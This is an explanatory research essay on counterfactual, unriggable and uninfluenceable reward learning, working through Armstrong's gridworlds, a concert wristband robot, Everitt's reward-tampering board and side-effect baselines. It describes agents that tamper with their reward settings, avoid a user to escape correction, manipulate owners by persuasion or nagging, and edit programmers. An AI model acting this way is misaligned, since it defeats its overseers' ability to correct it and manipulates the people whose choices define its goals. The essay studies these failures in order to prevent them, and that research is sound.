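| Doctor | Doctor | Stethoscope | 0.7 |
| Banker | Doctor | Stethoscope | −0.3 |
| Doctor | Banker | Money | −0.3 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. The agent averages 5.2 when the parents agree, which happens half the time, and gets −0.3 when they disagree.

The counterfactual agent learns nothing relevant from the father, so it asks the mother. That takes five moves, and the agent scores 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. An agent that ignored both parents and went straight to the money would score 4.9 by the same measure, twice as much as the standard agent.

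The counterfactual agent therefore gains very little by asking. The mother's answer raises its expected reward by 0.5, because half the time it earns a point for the stethoscope instead of nothing for the money. The walk takes four extra moves, which lower its reward by 0.4. If the penalty per move were above 0.125, the agent would stop asking and take the money. A counterfactual reward removes the incentive to rig the answer, but the agent still asks only when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the penalty for getting it. Armstrong and colleagues report that both agents learnt slowly in this case, and I suspect the small differences in reward between policies are part of the reason.

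When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and score 5.2. The counterfactual agent departs from its default policy because the father's answer reveals exactly what the mother would have said and takes two fewer moves to get.

### How much depends on the choice of standard?

Armstrong and colleagues stipulate that the counterfactual process is correct and measure both agents against it. The counterfactual agent is trained to maximise that measure, so once it has found its best policy, the other agent cannot score higher.

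If we assume instead that the original process is correct, the ranking reverses. The standard agent's nominal scores in the first three cases (9.5, 4.9 and 5.2) become its true scores, while the counterfactual agent, behaving as before, would score 4.9, 0.4 and 5.0. The counterfactual agent loses points in the first two cases because it never asks, so the original process leaves the reward function undecided. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent loses by departing from the counterfactual standard, but it can't show that the standard is right.

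Some of the results are informative even without that stipulation. The detour to the mother in the first case wastes 0.4 whichever career is correct, so we can call it a mistake without accepting the counterfactual standard. The refusal to ask is a mistake if the parents' opinion matters even when the agent hasn't heard it. It would look just as bad if the default were to ask the father, since he would say "doctor" too.

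The result with independent answers, however, depends entirely on the choice of the mother. If the default were to walk west to the father, the correct reward function would be the one he names. Both agents would ask him and score 5.2, and the gap between 5.0 and 2.45 would disappear. The mother is the authority on careers only because the designers chose a default policy that leads to her, and nothing else in the gridworld makes her a better authority than the father.

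The test was also easier than real use would be. Armstrong and colleagues gave the agents the correct probabilities for the parents' answers, and with this default the counterfactual calculation reduces to "the correct reward function is the one the mother names". The agents never had to work out how a person would behave in circumstances they hadn't seen. Nobody had to define "asking" or "parent" either, because entering a square counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that such definitions could be a serious problem outside the gridworld, and suggest trying the methods on common benchmark problems to see how general the effects are.

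### The wristband robot's accounts

Armstrong and O'Rourke work out the concert robot example on paper. The robot gives everyone a wristband so it can sell more drinks. They calculate its choices exactly, so we can compare nominal and true values here too.

When the drinks reward depends on the actual wristband, the robot earns almost a full point per guest by giving everyone a wristband, because a human catches only one guest in 200. The robot loses a point for that guest, who gets no drink. If the robot judges by appearance, it earns half a point per guest in sales, minus 1/300 of a point in penalties.

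If the drinks reward instead depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband under the default policy of always checking identity cards, giving everyone a wristband earns exactly 0 on average. It gains a point for each adult and loses a point for each minor, even if a human catches the mistake before the robot serves the minor.

Judging by appearance does better. Two thirds of the guests who look old enough are adults and one third are minors, so the robot averages a third of a point on them. It averages zero on guests who look too young. When a human occasionally corrects its refusal of an adult, the robot loses a point at the door but regains it at the bar. Half of the guests look old enough, so the overall average is one sixth of a point.

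| What the robot does at the door | Average if the actual wristband counts | Average if the default's wristband counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a wristband | 0.99 | 0 |
| Judges by appearance | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The first column is the robot's nominal value before the change, and the second corresponds to the true value in the gridworld. Serving minors is illegal at this venue, so there is a reason apart from the default to accept the second column as the right measure. Checking every identity card by default reveals a fact that already mattered to the people running the concert. I find this a better argument for the method than the gridworld result with independent answers, where the mother's opinion counts only because of the default.

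The new reward also changes why the robot gives out wristbands. Giving one is now an easy way to collect evidence, as well as being less likely than a refusal to incur a penalty. When a guest looks old enough, the robot would serve them with or without a wristband, so withholding one can't change that decision. Giving one might, because a human may check the guest and take the wristband away, and the robot then learns that the guest is a minor.

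The robot still serves almost a third of the minors and refuses almost a third of the adults, because appearance is misleading one time in three and human checks are rare. It would ask everyone for identification if the penalty for asking were less than a third of a point instead of a full point. The counterfactual reward gives the robot the right thing to guess, and the other rewards and penalties determine how carefully it checks the guess.

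### Predicting a correction

In both of these examples, the agent influences the evidence or events that determine its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses a gridworld where the agent can also change the reward function directly. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a board with a goal area. Its implemented reward function, meaning the one installed in it at a given time, has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. On every turn, the agent receives the rock setting for each rock in the goal area and the diamond setting for each diamond there.

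The user wants diamonds and no rocks in the goal area, but the implemented reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both of the reward function's settings. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on that setting's square.

A standard agent sets both settings to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. Another type of agent uses its current reward function to evaluate future outcomes. If it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it leaves the settings alone but avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. A variant that plans as if its reward function will never change does not avoid the user or change the settings.

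The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the user and stay there. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has already explored the board and learnt how the user makes corrections. It can then predict that a visit would have led to a reward function that favours diamonds, so it collects diamonds without visiting the user first. It also has no reason to flip the settings, because flipping them wouldn't change what the user would have done under the default policy.

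This is an argument about what the best policy for each design would be. Everitt and colleagues have published a working version of the board, but leave it to future work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test whether they behave as intended.

They also warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This could happen on the same board if the default were to stand still. An agent following it would never reach the user, so the implemented reward function would go on rewarding rocks. The counterfactual agent would therefore keep pushing rocks into the goal area, even if it crossed the user's square and the user corrected its settings.

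## Should the default be to do nothing or only to learn?

On the board with rocks and diamonds, a default of walking to the user leads the agent to collect diamonds, while a default of standing still leads it to collect rocks. The counterfactual reward formula works with either default, so the designer has to choose one. Armstrong mainly considers two kinds of default in his posts. Under an inactive default, the agent does nothing or was never switched on. Under a pure-learning default, it only tries to find out what the human wants.

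### Off, idle or shut down

In most test worlds there is only one way of doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give their agents a "noop" action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one turn. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* also treats an agent that always did nothing as equivalent to one that nobody turned on. Treating these cases as the same is harmless if nobody is watching, but a counterfactual reward depends on a person's decision, and people react differently to a machine that is off, one that is on but idle, and one that has just shut itself down.

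The envelope instruction uses the first of these, because it refers to what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the same condition to measure how much an AI changes the world. To make this condition a definite event, they send the start signal along a wire through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then works out what the world would have been like if the gas had blocked the signal. The chance can be as small as the designers like, because the probability of one event given another doesn't depend on how likely the second event is.

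People's reactions to a failed start signal could spoil the default. *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes two possible reactions when a signal that was almost certain to work fails. People might decide that all their models of the world are wrong and start behaving wildly. Or they might say, "well, that was embarrassing - let's turn the AI on anyway". If they panic, the reward depends on what panicking people would choose. If they try again, the imagined world soon contains a running AI that can influence their choice, which the default was supposed to prevent.

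*Humans get different counterfactuals* proposes to fix this by sending the signal through two stages. The first lets it through 99 per cent of the time, and the second almost always does. People can't tell which stage blocked a signal, but the AI defines its counterfactual by the second. If the second stage fails one time in a million, people who see an inactive machine should think an ordinary first-stage fault about ten thousand times more likely, so they have no reason to doubt their models of the world.

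However, the designers have good reason to try again, as people normally do after an ordinary fault. Armstrong and Levinstein expect this, and suggest that another of Armstrong's methods might stop the AI from taking later attempts into account, but they don't work out the details. A simpler precaution would be for the designers to agree beforehand that if the machine fails to start, they will write down its reward function before trying again.

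Now suppose the machine is on but takes the null action every turn. Its owner might restart it, look for a bug or return it to the shop, and might never choose a reward function for it. *Stratified learning and action* also mentions that the AI could turn itself off. The owner would then see it start and stop, which looks deliberate. They might conclude that it found something wrong, or rewrite its reward function to discourage it from shutting down. These reactions are guesses, but the agent's world model has to include a guess of this kind, because the reward is whatever people would choose after reacting.

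Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to put the AI in a sealed box would help here. The box is meant to hide whether the AI is active, so that the AI can affect the world only through its decisions. If people can't tell whether the machine is off or idle, the two defaults should lead to the same choice. The never-switched-on version also has a technical advantage, because it can be awkward for an agent to reason about what would happen if it chose differently than it does. *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests that the default could then be some outside event that stops anyone from turning the AI on.

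### Doing nothing from the start, or from now on

The counterfactual reward assumes that the agent follows the default from the first turn. A designer could instead restart the default on every turn, so that the reward depends on what people would choose if the agent did nothing from then on. This would keep the imagined world closer to the real one, but it would also include the effects of everything the agent had already done. Suppose a robot spends the morning persuading its owner to prefer cooking to tidying. By noon, the owner would choose cooking even if the robot said nothing more. If the last calculation of the day sets the reward, the robot can manipulate it through persuasion. If each calculation applies only to the action taken on that turn, persuasion is less useful, but the robot may abandon in the afternoon the goal it was pursuing in the morning.

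Research on side effects has compared both kinds of inactivity. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to do its task without needless damage, so they subtract a penalty from its reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ determines how much that difference counts. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily each possible state can be reached from $s_{t+1}$, compared with $s'_{t+1}$.

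If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent interferes with changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the sushi. When they used relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. It left the sushi alone when they changed the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout.

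That inaction baseline caused a different problem. In another test, a belt carried a vase towards a fall that would break it, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counted as a difference from the baseline. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, and with a sixth it sometimes did. No version caused this when the baseline restarted every turn, because the agent was then penalized only once for moving the vase.

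Restarting the baseline has its own problem, which Vika (Krakovna's forum name) illustrates with a car in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). The car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. Once it is moving, doing nothing means running the pedestrian over. The agent has already been penalized for accelerating and gets no credit for braking, so it has no reason to stop. A baseline that starts before the journey avoids this, because the car never moves there. Armstrong comments under the post that the restarting penalty is also inconsistent over time.

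Only some of these findings apply to a counterfactual reward. For example, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, since it isn't penalized for making the real world differ from the imagined one. *Low impact*, a page on the reference site Arbital, describes another danger that doesn't apply. An AI told to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. A counterfactual agent would gain nothing by this, because editing real people doesn't change what the imagined people chose.

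The starting point matters for both methods. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that a baseline of always having done nothing stays the same whatever the agent does, even if the agent builds another agent to act for it. A counterfactual reward also needs to be independent of the agent's actions, so its default policy should apply from the beginning.

Doing nothing can also be a strange default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as a better default, but find it hard to define such a policy without reference to the task. The problem would be more serious for a counterfactual reward, which would be whatever the passengers would have chosen after the crash.

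In the discussion under the 2020 post, Vika explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is limited to avoiding blaming the agent for events it didn't cause, and inactivity serves that purpose fairly well. The choice of default matters more for a counterfactual reward, because the imagined events determine what the agent should achieve.

### Nobody asks the question

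An inactive default is attractive because under it the agent can't pressure the person whose choice defines its reward. It wouldn't flatter them, wear them down or decide what they see, so their choice would come from causes that exist without the agent.

The drawback of a do-nothing default is that nobody asks the person anything. Someone who has no machine to instruct, or whose machine appears to be broken, may never think about what it ought to do. The reward-learning process must still return an answer at the end of the imagined run, but that answer may contain no information about the person.

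The gridworld with two parents shows how badly this can turn out. Armstrong and colleagues used a default that walks to the mother. If it had avoided both parents instead, neither would have answered, and the counterfactual reward would be the same even mixture of banker and doctor in all four environments. The agent would take the money, even if both parents would have told it to become a doctor. Asking them wouldn't help, because their answers would be evidence about what they say when asked, and the default policy never asks them.

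The envelope example avoids this problem only because somebody will write in the envelope anyway. An inactive default therefore suits cases where people will settle the question without any prompting from the agent. Designers could arrange this by choosing a person, giving them a week and some advisers, and having them write down a reward function whether or not the machine works. Somebody would then have asked the question without the agent exerting any pressure.

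An inactive default also removes only the agent's own influence. If an advertiser or another AI would have talked the owner into something while the agent was off, the result counts as the owner's choice. A commenter under *Simplified explanation of stratification* noticed this weakness in their own related proposal, which treated only the agent's influence as undesirable. They concluded that the method needs a richer set of imagined situations, including some in which humans exist indefinitely, because otherwise there might be nobody left whose opinion could define the reward.

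### A learner that exists only in imagination

An agent whose default is the "obsessive learning policy" imagines that it had only studied human values, works out what it would have concluded, and acts on that conclusion. Two simple examples are the default robot at the concert, which asks every guest for identification, and the gridworld agent that walks to the mother. Unlike the child, a pure learner earns nothing from either career, so it has no reason to prefer the answer "banker".

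Armstrong's post *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* (2016) applies the pure-learning default to instructions in ordinary language. If an AI has to interpret an instruction such as "increase human happiness" while earning reward for carrying it out, it will benefit from an interpretation that is easy to satisfy. Under Armstrong's proposal, the phrase means whatever a pure learner would have concluded that it means. The acting AI tries to predict that conclusion and gains nothing by favoring an easier interpretation.

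A machine that cares only about learning could be dangerous, but nobody has to run the learner. *Simplified explanation of stratification* considers a learner that would take people apart to see what they prefer. If the preferences it would have discovered clearly include not being taken apart, the real agent will leave people intact and try to deduce what the learner would have found.

This protection depends on the learner reaching the right conclusion. If the dissection would have produced garbled preferences with no objection to dissection, the agent's reward wouldn't contain that objection. The agent also has to predict the result of a process nobody has carried out, which may be difficult when the process is so unlike normal human experience.

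A default policy of only learning can also distort the reward in less gruesome ways. Suppose the hypothetical learner asks its owner the same question forty times a day, because each repetition might reveal a little more. By the fortieth time, the owner will say whatever makes it stop. The real robot never asks so often, but it pursues the goal that the exhausted owner would have given it. Leading questions would also distort the reward, as would explaining the advantages of one option in detail and barely mentioning the other.

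An agent that only learns can also have an incentive to manipulate its owner. If its score depends on how certain it becomes, it scores higher when the owner's values are easy to learn, whether or not they are easy to satisfy. The owner's idea of happiness, for example, may be complicated and change with their mood. The agent would become certain much sooner by persuading them that happiness means smiling than by finding out what they originally thought.

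Armstrong gives two warnings in *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean*. First, the learning algorithm must not change how people understand the words or assume that the simpler interpretation is always better. Second, people don't yet know what their words mean outside familiar circumstances. Most people can say whether a friend is happy, but they might disagree about a person who is permanently sedated and content. A learner would have to extend the concept of happiness to cases like that, and two careful learners might extend it differently.

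The commenter under *Simplified explanation of stratification* proposed a way to distinguish teaching people from manipulating them. Suppose that, without any interference from the AI, a person's beliefs would gradually settle on the reward function $u^*$. An action $a$ helps the person learn if it makes them more confident in $u^*$ at time $t$ than they would have been if the AI had done nothing throughout:

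$$P^H_t(u^*\mid a)>P^H_t(u^*\mid\varnothing).$$

The superscript $H$ means this is the human's probability, not the AI's. The test combines the two defaults, since inactivity determines where the person's opinion should end up and the learner may only help them get there sooner. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter realised that Armstrong instead had in mind that people might learn from an AI in a way that changes for the better where their beliefs settle. The commenter wasn't sure that this was desirable. The test would rule out such learning, along with any question that makes a person think of something they would otherwise have missed.

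### Tidying or cooking

The choice of default can matter a lot. Suppose a household robot has time either to tidy the house or to cook a meal, and its owner's choice between them determines which reward function is correct. A tidy house is worth 6 under the tidying function, a cooked meal is worth 8 under the cooking function, and each is worth nothing under the other function. If nobody mentions the matter, the owner would choose tidying with probability 0.7. A neutral question lowers this probability to 0.5, perhaps because it makes the owner think about dinner. If the robot keeps pressing the owner, the probability falls to 0.2.

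Under the inactive default, tidying is therefore worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 to the robot, and cooking 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The same calculation for the other two defaults gives the rest of the table.

| Default policy | Probability of tidying | Value of tidying | Value of cooking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the owner alone | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 | Tidy |
| Ask once, neutrally | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Cook |
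| Keep pressing | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 | Cook |

The best action is tidying in the first row and cooking in the second, although the robot, the owner and the house are the same. The switch happens when the probability of tidying falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. All three rewards are uninfluenceable, so the robot can't rig any of them once the designer has fixed the default.

The robot's best score is highest in the last row, but this doesn't justify making pressing the owner the default, because each row uses a different standard of success. The last standard makes the more valuable task more likely to be the correct one. If the robot could choose its own default, it would choose to press, which would be another way to rig its reward. A designer who tries several defaults and keeps the one with the highest score makes the same mistake.

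Suppose questions only ever change people's answers from tidying to cooking. The three probabilities then correspond to four kinds of owner, so we can see whose answers are changing.

| Share of owners | Left alone | Asked neutrally | Pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Tidying | Tidying | Tidying |
| 30% | Tidying | Tidying | Cooking |
| 20% | Tidying | Cooking | Cooking |
| 30% | Cooking | Cooking | Cooking |

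Half the owners, in the first and last rows, give the same answer whatever the robot does. Those in the second row give in under pressure, and few designers would want the robot's reward to depend on that. The third row is harder to judge. These owners choose tidying if nobody raises the subject and cooking if somebody asks. The question may have reminded them that they were hungry, and so helped them choose well, or they may have taken it as a hint that the robot would rather cook.

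The commenter's test would count the neutral question as interference for owners in the third row, since it moves them away from the answer they would have reached alone. A designer who thinks people usually choose better after considering both options would disagree. The disagreement is about when a person's answer deserves respect, and the counterfactual calculation can't settle it, because the designer has to choose a default first.

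The default also determines what the robot can infer from a real answer. Suppose the robot asks once, neutrally, and the owner says "cooking". If the default is to ask that question, then cooking is correct. If the default is to leave the owner alone, tidying still has a 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 probability of being correct, because two fifths of the people who give this answer would have chosen tidying if they had not been asked.

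### Values that survive a change of default

In a discussion under *Uninfluenceable agents*, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor describes two views of value learning that help to explain when the choice of default matters. Optimists assume that a person's values already exist when the agent starts, so the agent only has to discover them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, relies on this assumption. Pessimists reply that people construct some of their values later, by reflecting over time, so when the agent starts there is no historical fact about those values for it to discover.

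Taylor thinks each view is right about different values. Narrow values concern things like whether you are enjoying yourself now and whether you are in control of your AI systems. Most of them probably exist at the start, though they are not all consistent with each other. Ambitious values concern how the universe should be in the long run, and they are consistent enough to rank every possible outcome. People mostly don't start with ambitious values detailed enough to act on.

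Armstrong replied that he was thinking in terms of counterfactuals. In his view, narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning is "much more floppy" and depends on the details. For example, an owner doesn't want the robot to flood the kitchen, whether it leaves them alone, asks politely or asks repeatedly. But their opinion of what humanity should do with the next thousand years might depend on who asks, what they read first and how long they have to think.

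Designers could therefore estimate the counterfactual reward under several reasonable defaults and compare the results. If the results agree, the choice of default hardly matters, and an inactive default is adequate if people would express a view without the agent's help. If the results disagree, as they do for owners in the middle two rows of the table, the choice of default partly determines the answer.

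Both defaults are also weakest for ambitious values. If the default is to do nothing, people may never do the reflection needed to form such values. An agent that only learns could guide them through it, but would then have a lot of influence over the values they reached. "Increase human happiness" is an ambitious instruction if it covers the whole future, which is why Armstrong's warning about unfamiliar circumstances is so serious.

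Taylor has a further objection to learning ambitious values, such as humanity's long-term goals. She argues that the only plausible method is to rely on a process of reflection that we already trust. But if we trust it to tell us how valuable an outcome is, we could ask it directly which action the agent should take, since the two questions seem about equally difficult. She also sees no good account of how an agent cleverer than its overseers could pursue their narrow values when those values look inconsistent to it.

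Another commenter asked why anyone would care now about the result of reflection if ambitious values appeared only at the end of it. The commenter thought a person's values are already implicit in how their brain works, even if they can't state them, and that some principle of simplicity should pick out the correct interpretation. Taylor agreed that the workings of the brain come before both behaviour and ambitious values. But she denied that ambitious values cause present behaviour, so an agent can't recover those values by assuming that people already act on them.

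Taylor's answer to why people care about the result of their reflection was that this concern is itself a narrow value. If she is right, there may be a way to choose between defaults that depends less on the default itself. People's views about how they want to make up their minds could be more stable than the conclusions they reach. For example, an owner whom a robot has nagged into choosing cooking may sincerely want dinner but still say that nagging is a bad way to find out what they want.

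## Does the world model settle what the human would have chosen?

Once the designer has chosen a default policy, the agent has to use its world model to work out what the human would have chosen under it. But the agent sees only one history, and usually not the one the default would have produced. Two world models can therefore assign the same probability to everything the agent might observe and still differ on what the human would have chosen.

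Armstrong's example is a household robot that will either tidy or cook. It can wait for its owner to decide, or it can pick a task at random. In both cases it observes "tidying" or "cooking" with equal probability. The default policy is to wait, so the correct reward function is the one the owner would have chosen.

At least three world models fit this description. In a "late chance" model, nothing at the start determines the owner's choice. If the robot waits, the owner in effect tosses a coin, and the robot's random pick is another toss. In a "separate facts" model, the starting state determines both what the owner would say and what the robot would randomly pick, and the two are unrelated. In a "shared fact" model, one hidden fact determines both, so the random pick always matches what the owner would have said. The table shows the probability that tidying is correct under each model.

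| World model | At the start | The robot waits and the owner says "tidying" | The robot picks at random and gets "tidying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate facts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared fact | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the strangest. The robot has followed the default policy and heard the answer, but its reward is still an even mixture of tidying and cooking. The counterfactual calculation uses observations only to decide which environment the robot is in, and the late chance model contains only one environment. Hearing the answer therefore doesn't change the reward, because the robot still calculates what would happen if it waited as though the owner would toss the coin again.

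Suppose, as before, that a tidy house is worth 6 under the tidying function and a meal is worth 8 under the cooking function. With late chance, tidying is worth 3 and cooking 4, so the robot cooks even if its owner has just told it to tidy. With separate facts, it waits and does as the owner says, which is worth 7 on average. With a shared fact, picking at random is also worth 7, because the robot treats its own random pick as evidence of what the owner wants. If waiting reduces the reward at all, the robot won't wait.

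A shared fact is implausible if the robot tosses a real coin, but ordinary if the robot asks somebody else. For example, the father's answer may reveal everything or nothing about the mother's, but a child who can ask only one parent hears "banker" half the time either way.

A programmer can also easily build in late chance by accident. Suppose the owner's choice depends on what is in the fridge. If the programmer leaves the fridge out of the model and writes "the owner says tidying with probability 0.5", the agent cannot learn the reward.

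### Rolling the dice in advance

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) distinguishes two ways environments can agree. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment with a hidden state. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state. Two POMDPs are equivalent if an agent can't tell from its actions and observations which one it is in. The robot's three models are all equivalent.

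Counterfactual equivalence is stricter. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if several agents, all in the same environment with the same luck, couldn't tell which of the two they were in by comparing their histories. Having the same luck means that if two agents take the same action in the same state on the same turn, they move to the same next state and make the same observation.

To make "the same luck" precise, Armstrong uses a list $\pi_\mu$ of how every chance event would turn out. It gives the initial state, the state that would follow each action from each state on each turn, and the observation each state would produce. If agent $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$, the probability that every agent $i$ sees its history $h_i$ is

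$$\sum_{\pi_\mu}\mu(\pi_\mu)\prod_i \mu(h_i\mid\pi_\mu,\pi_i).$$

Two environments are counterfactually equivalent if they assign the same probability to every collection of policies and histories. The late chance and separate facts models are equivalent in this sense, but the shared fact model is not equivalent to either. For example, one robot waiting and hearing "tidying" while another picks at random and gets "cooking" has probability one quarter in the first two models, but is impossible in the shared fact model.

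But late chance and separate facts have different rows in the table above, so even counterfactual equivalence doesn't settle the counterfactual reward. The formula in *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, a technical note on the same examples, helps to explain why. Suppose the agent has really seen the history $h_n$, and we want the probability of a different history $h_m$ that begins with the same $t$ turns, $h_t$. The note defines it as

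$$\sum_{s}\mu(s_t=s\mid h_n)\,\mu(h_m\mid h_t,s_t=s).$$

We use everything that really happened to infer the hidden state $s_t$ at the point where the real and imagined histories diverge, then run the environment forward again from there. What we learn about the state carries over into the imagined history, but the outcomes of later chance events do not. We can therefore infer the owner's choice from their real answer if the choice is already part of $s_t$, but not if chance produces it later.

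A designer can avoid this by putting all the randomness in the initial state. Armstrong proves that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns, there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which only the initial state is uncertain. The construction adds the list $\pi_\mu$ and the turn number to the state. A list is drawn at random at the start, and each action then looks up the next entry. This is like rolling all the dice for a board game beforehand and writing down the results, which makes no difference to the players. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), a paper on using counterfactuals to train agents, similarly represents any POMDP using deterministic functions and independent noise variables.

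Rewriting the late chance model in this way gives the separate facts model, and the owner's answer becomes informative. The same holds generally if the default policy doesn't itself randomise. An agent that follows the default in a deterministic environment sees exactly the history the default leads to, so the counterfactual reward is the one people actually gave it, which most designers would want at a minimum.

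### More than one rewriting

The model can be rewritten in more than one way. The robot's late chance model has five states and two actions, and the mechanical construction turns it into an environment with 488,281,250 states, but Armstrong also gives a version with eight states. The mechanical version grows with the number of turns, and needs infinitely many states if the number of turns is unlimited.

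The choice between these two versions doesn't matter. Armstrong calls a learning process "pure" if it consists only of learning about the initial state of some deterministic environment that is counterfactually equivalent to the original. He proves that any pure process can be expressed in every other deterministic environment of that kind, so a designer can use the smallest one.

The choice between separate facts and a shared fact matters, even though both models are deterministic and fit the same observations. The mechanical construction leads to separate facts because it multiplies the probabilities of all the entries in the list. Multiplying them treats what would follow one action as independent of what would follow another from the same state. The robot's observations don't support that assumption, and for people it is often wrong. For example, an owner who chooses cooking when asked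 politely is probably more likely than average to choose it when left alone.

Before rewriting the model, the designer has to include in the hidden state whatever connects the owner's answers to different approaches, such as whether the owner is hungry. Otherwise those answers will be independent in the rewritten model, and a robot that asks a question will learn nothing about what the owner would have chosen if it hadn't asked.

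### Turning an unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one

A theorem of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much depends on the set of environments. For any unriggable learning process $\rho$ with a prior $\xi$, there is an uninfluenceable process $\rho'$ with its own environments and prior $\xi'$. Every observation has the same probability under both priors, and each complete history leads to the same expected reward function under both processes. Since only the expected reward function affects a policy's value, the agent's best policy is unchanged.

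In the example of the child with independent parents, the learning process is unriggable, but no rule can determine which career is correct when the parents disagree. The theorem therefore has to allow reward functions that were not among the candidates.

| Mother would say | Father would say | One possible reward function | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ | $2R_B$ |
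| Banker | Doctor | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 0 |
| Doctor | Banker | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 0 |
| Doctor | Doctor | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ | $2R_D$ |

The recipe behind the third column starts with an even mixture. For each parent who would say "banker", we add half of $R_B$ and subtract half of $R_D$, and for each who would say "doctor" we do the reverse. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the first two rows are equally likely, and their average is

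$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D\right)=R_B.$$

This is the reward function that the original process gives. The results also match for the other three histories and for the alternative in the last column.

But these functions don't seem to be what anybody wanted. In the gridworld, if both parents favour banking, the function in the third column gives 15 for the money and subtracts half a point for the stethoscope, besides the usual penalty for moving. Neither parent said that becoming a doctor was bad. If the parents disagree, one column rewards either career at half its usual value, while the other gives nothing for either. The child behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't use its behaviour to determine which column contains the "real" reward.

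Sometimes the theorem also needs strange environments. Armstrong and colleagues consider parents who write down their answers before the child picks one of them to follow. The child then sees both notes. If the notes disagree, the child knows which of the four ordinary environments it is in, but its reward still depends on which parent it picked. Those four environments can't account for this dependence, so the theorem adds twelve in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen are equally likely, and the impossible effects cancel out, leaving the child's observations with the same probabilities as before.

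*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later explanation of the theorem, gives an example with ordinary reward functions in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The two possible worlds are "the ghost favours banking" and "the ghost favours medicine". Each of the four histories the child might see has the same probability as it does with two independent parents, but now the child is learning a fact that it can't influence.

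The difference appears when the child gets new information. Reading its mother's diary can make the process riggable, because it changes only what the child expects of her. The ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally. The post concludes that a process that stays unriggable whatever new information arrives must be uninfluenceable.

The theorem therefore can't fix a flawed learning process. If we apply it to the chess player that swaps its reward functions and loses on purpose, we get an uninfluenceable process under which the best policy is still to swap and lose. The counterfactual construction, by contrast, changes what the agent should do. A proof that a learning process is uninfluenceable is reassuring only if we find the environments in that process plausible.

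### Average effects and individual effects

Medical statistics has a similar distinction. The effect of a drug on one patient is the difference between how that patient would fare with it and without it. The average effect is the mean of these differences across patients. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

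In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) relates his team's model to the one Everitt and colleagues use. Ryan Carey guesses in a comment on the post that being uninfluenceable is like requiring the agent's decision to have no individual effect on the reward function, whereas being unriggable only requires the average effect to be zero.

With independent parents, each of the four possible worlds corresponds to a patient. Asking the mother instead of the father makes no difference in the two worlds where they agree. Where only the mother would say "banker", it raises the probability of the banker reward function from 0 to 1, and where only the father would, it lowers it from 1 to 0. The average effect is zero, so the process is unriggable, but two of the individual effects are not. (The comparison is a loose one, since an unriggable process has to meet the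 condition after every partial history.)

It also suggests why influence is harder to detect than rigging. A drug trial can estimate an average effect by comparing two groups of patients, but no patient can both take the drug and not take it. Similarly, trials can show whether asking the mother produces more bankers than asking the father, but not whether a particular child who asked one parent would have got a different answer by asking the other.

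### What experiments can and cannot settle

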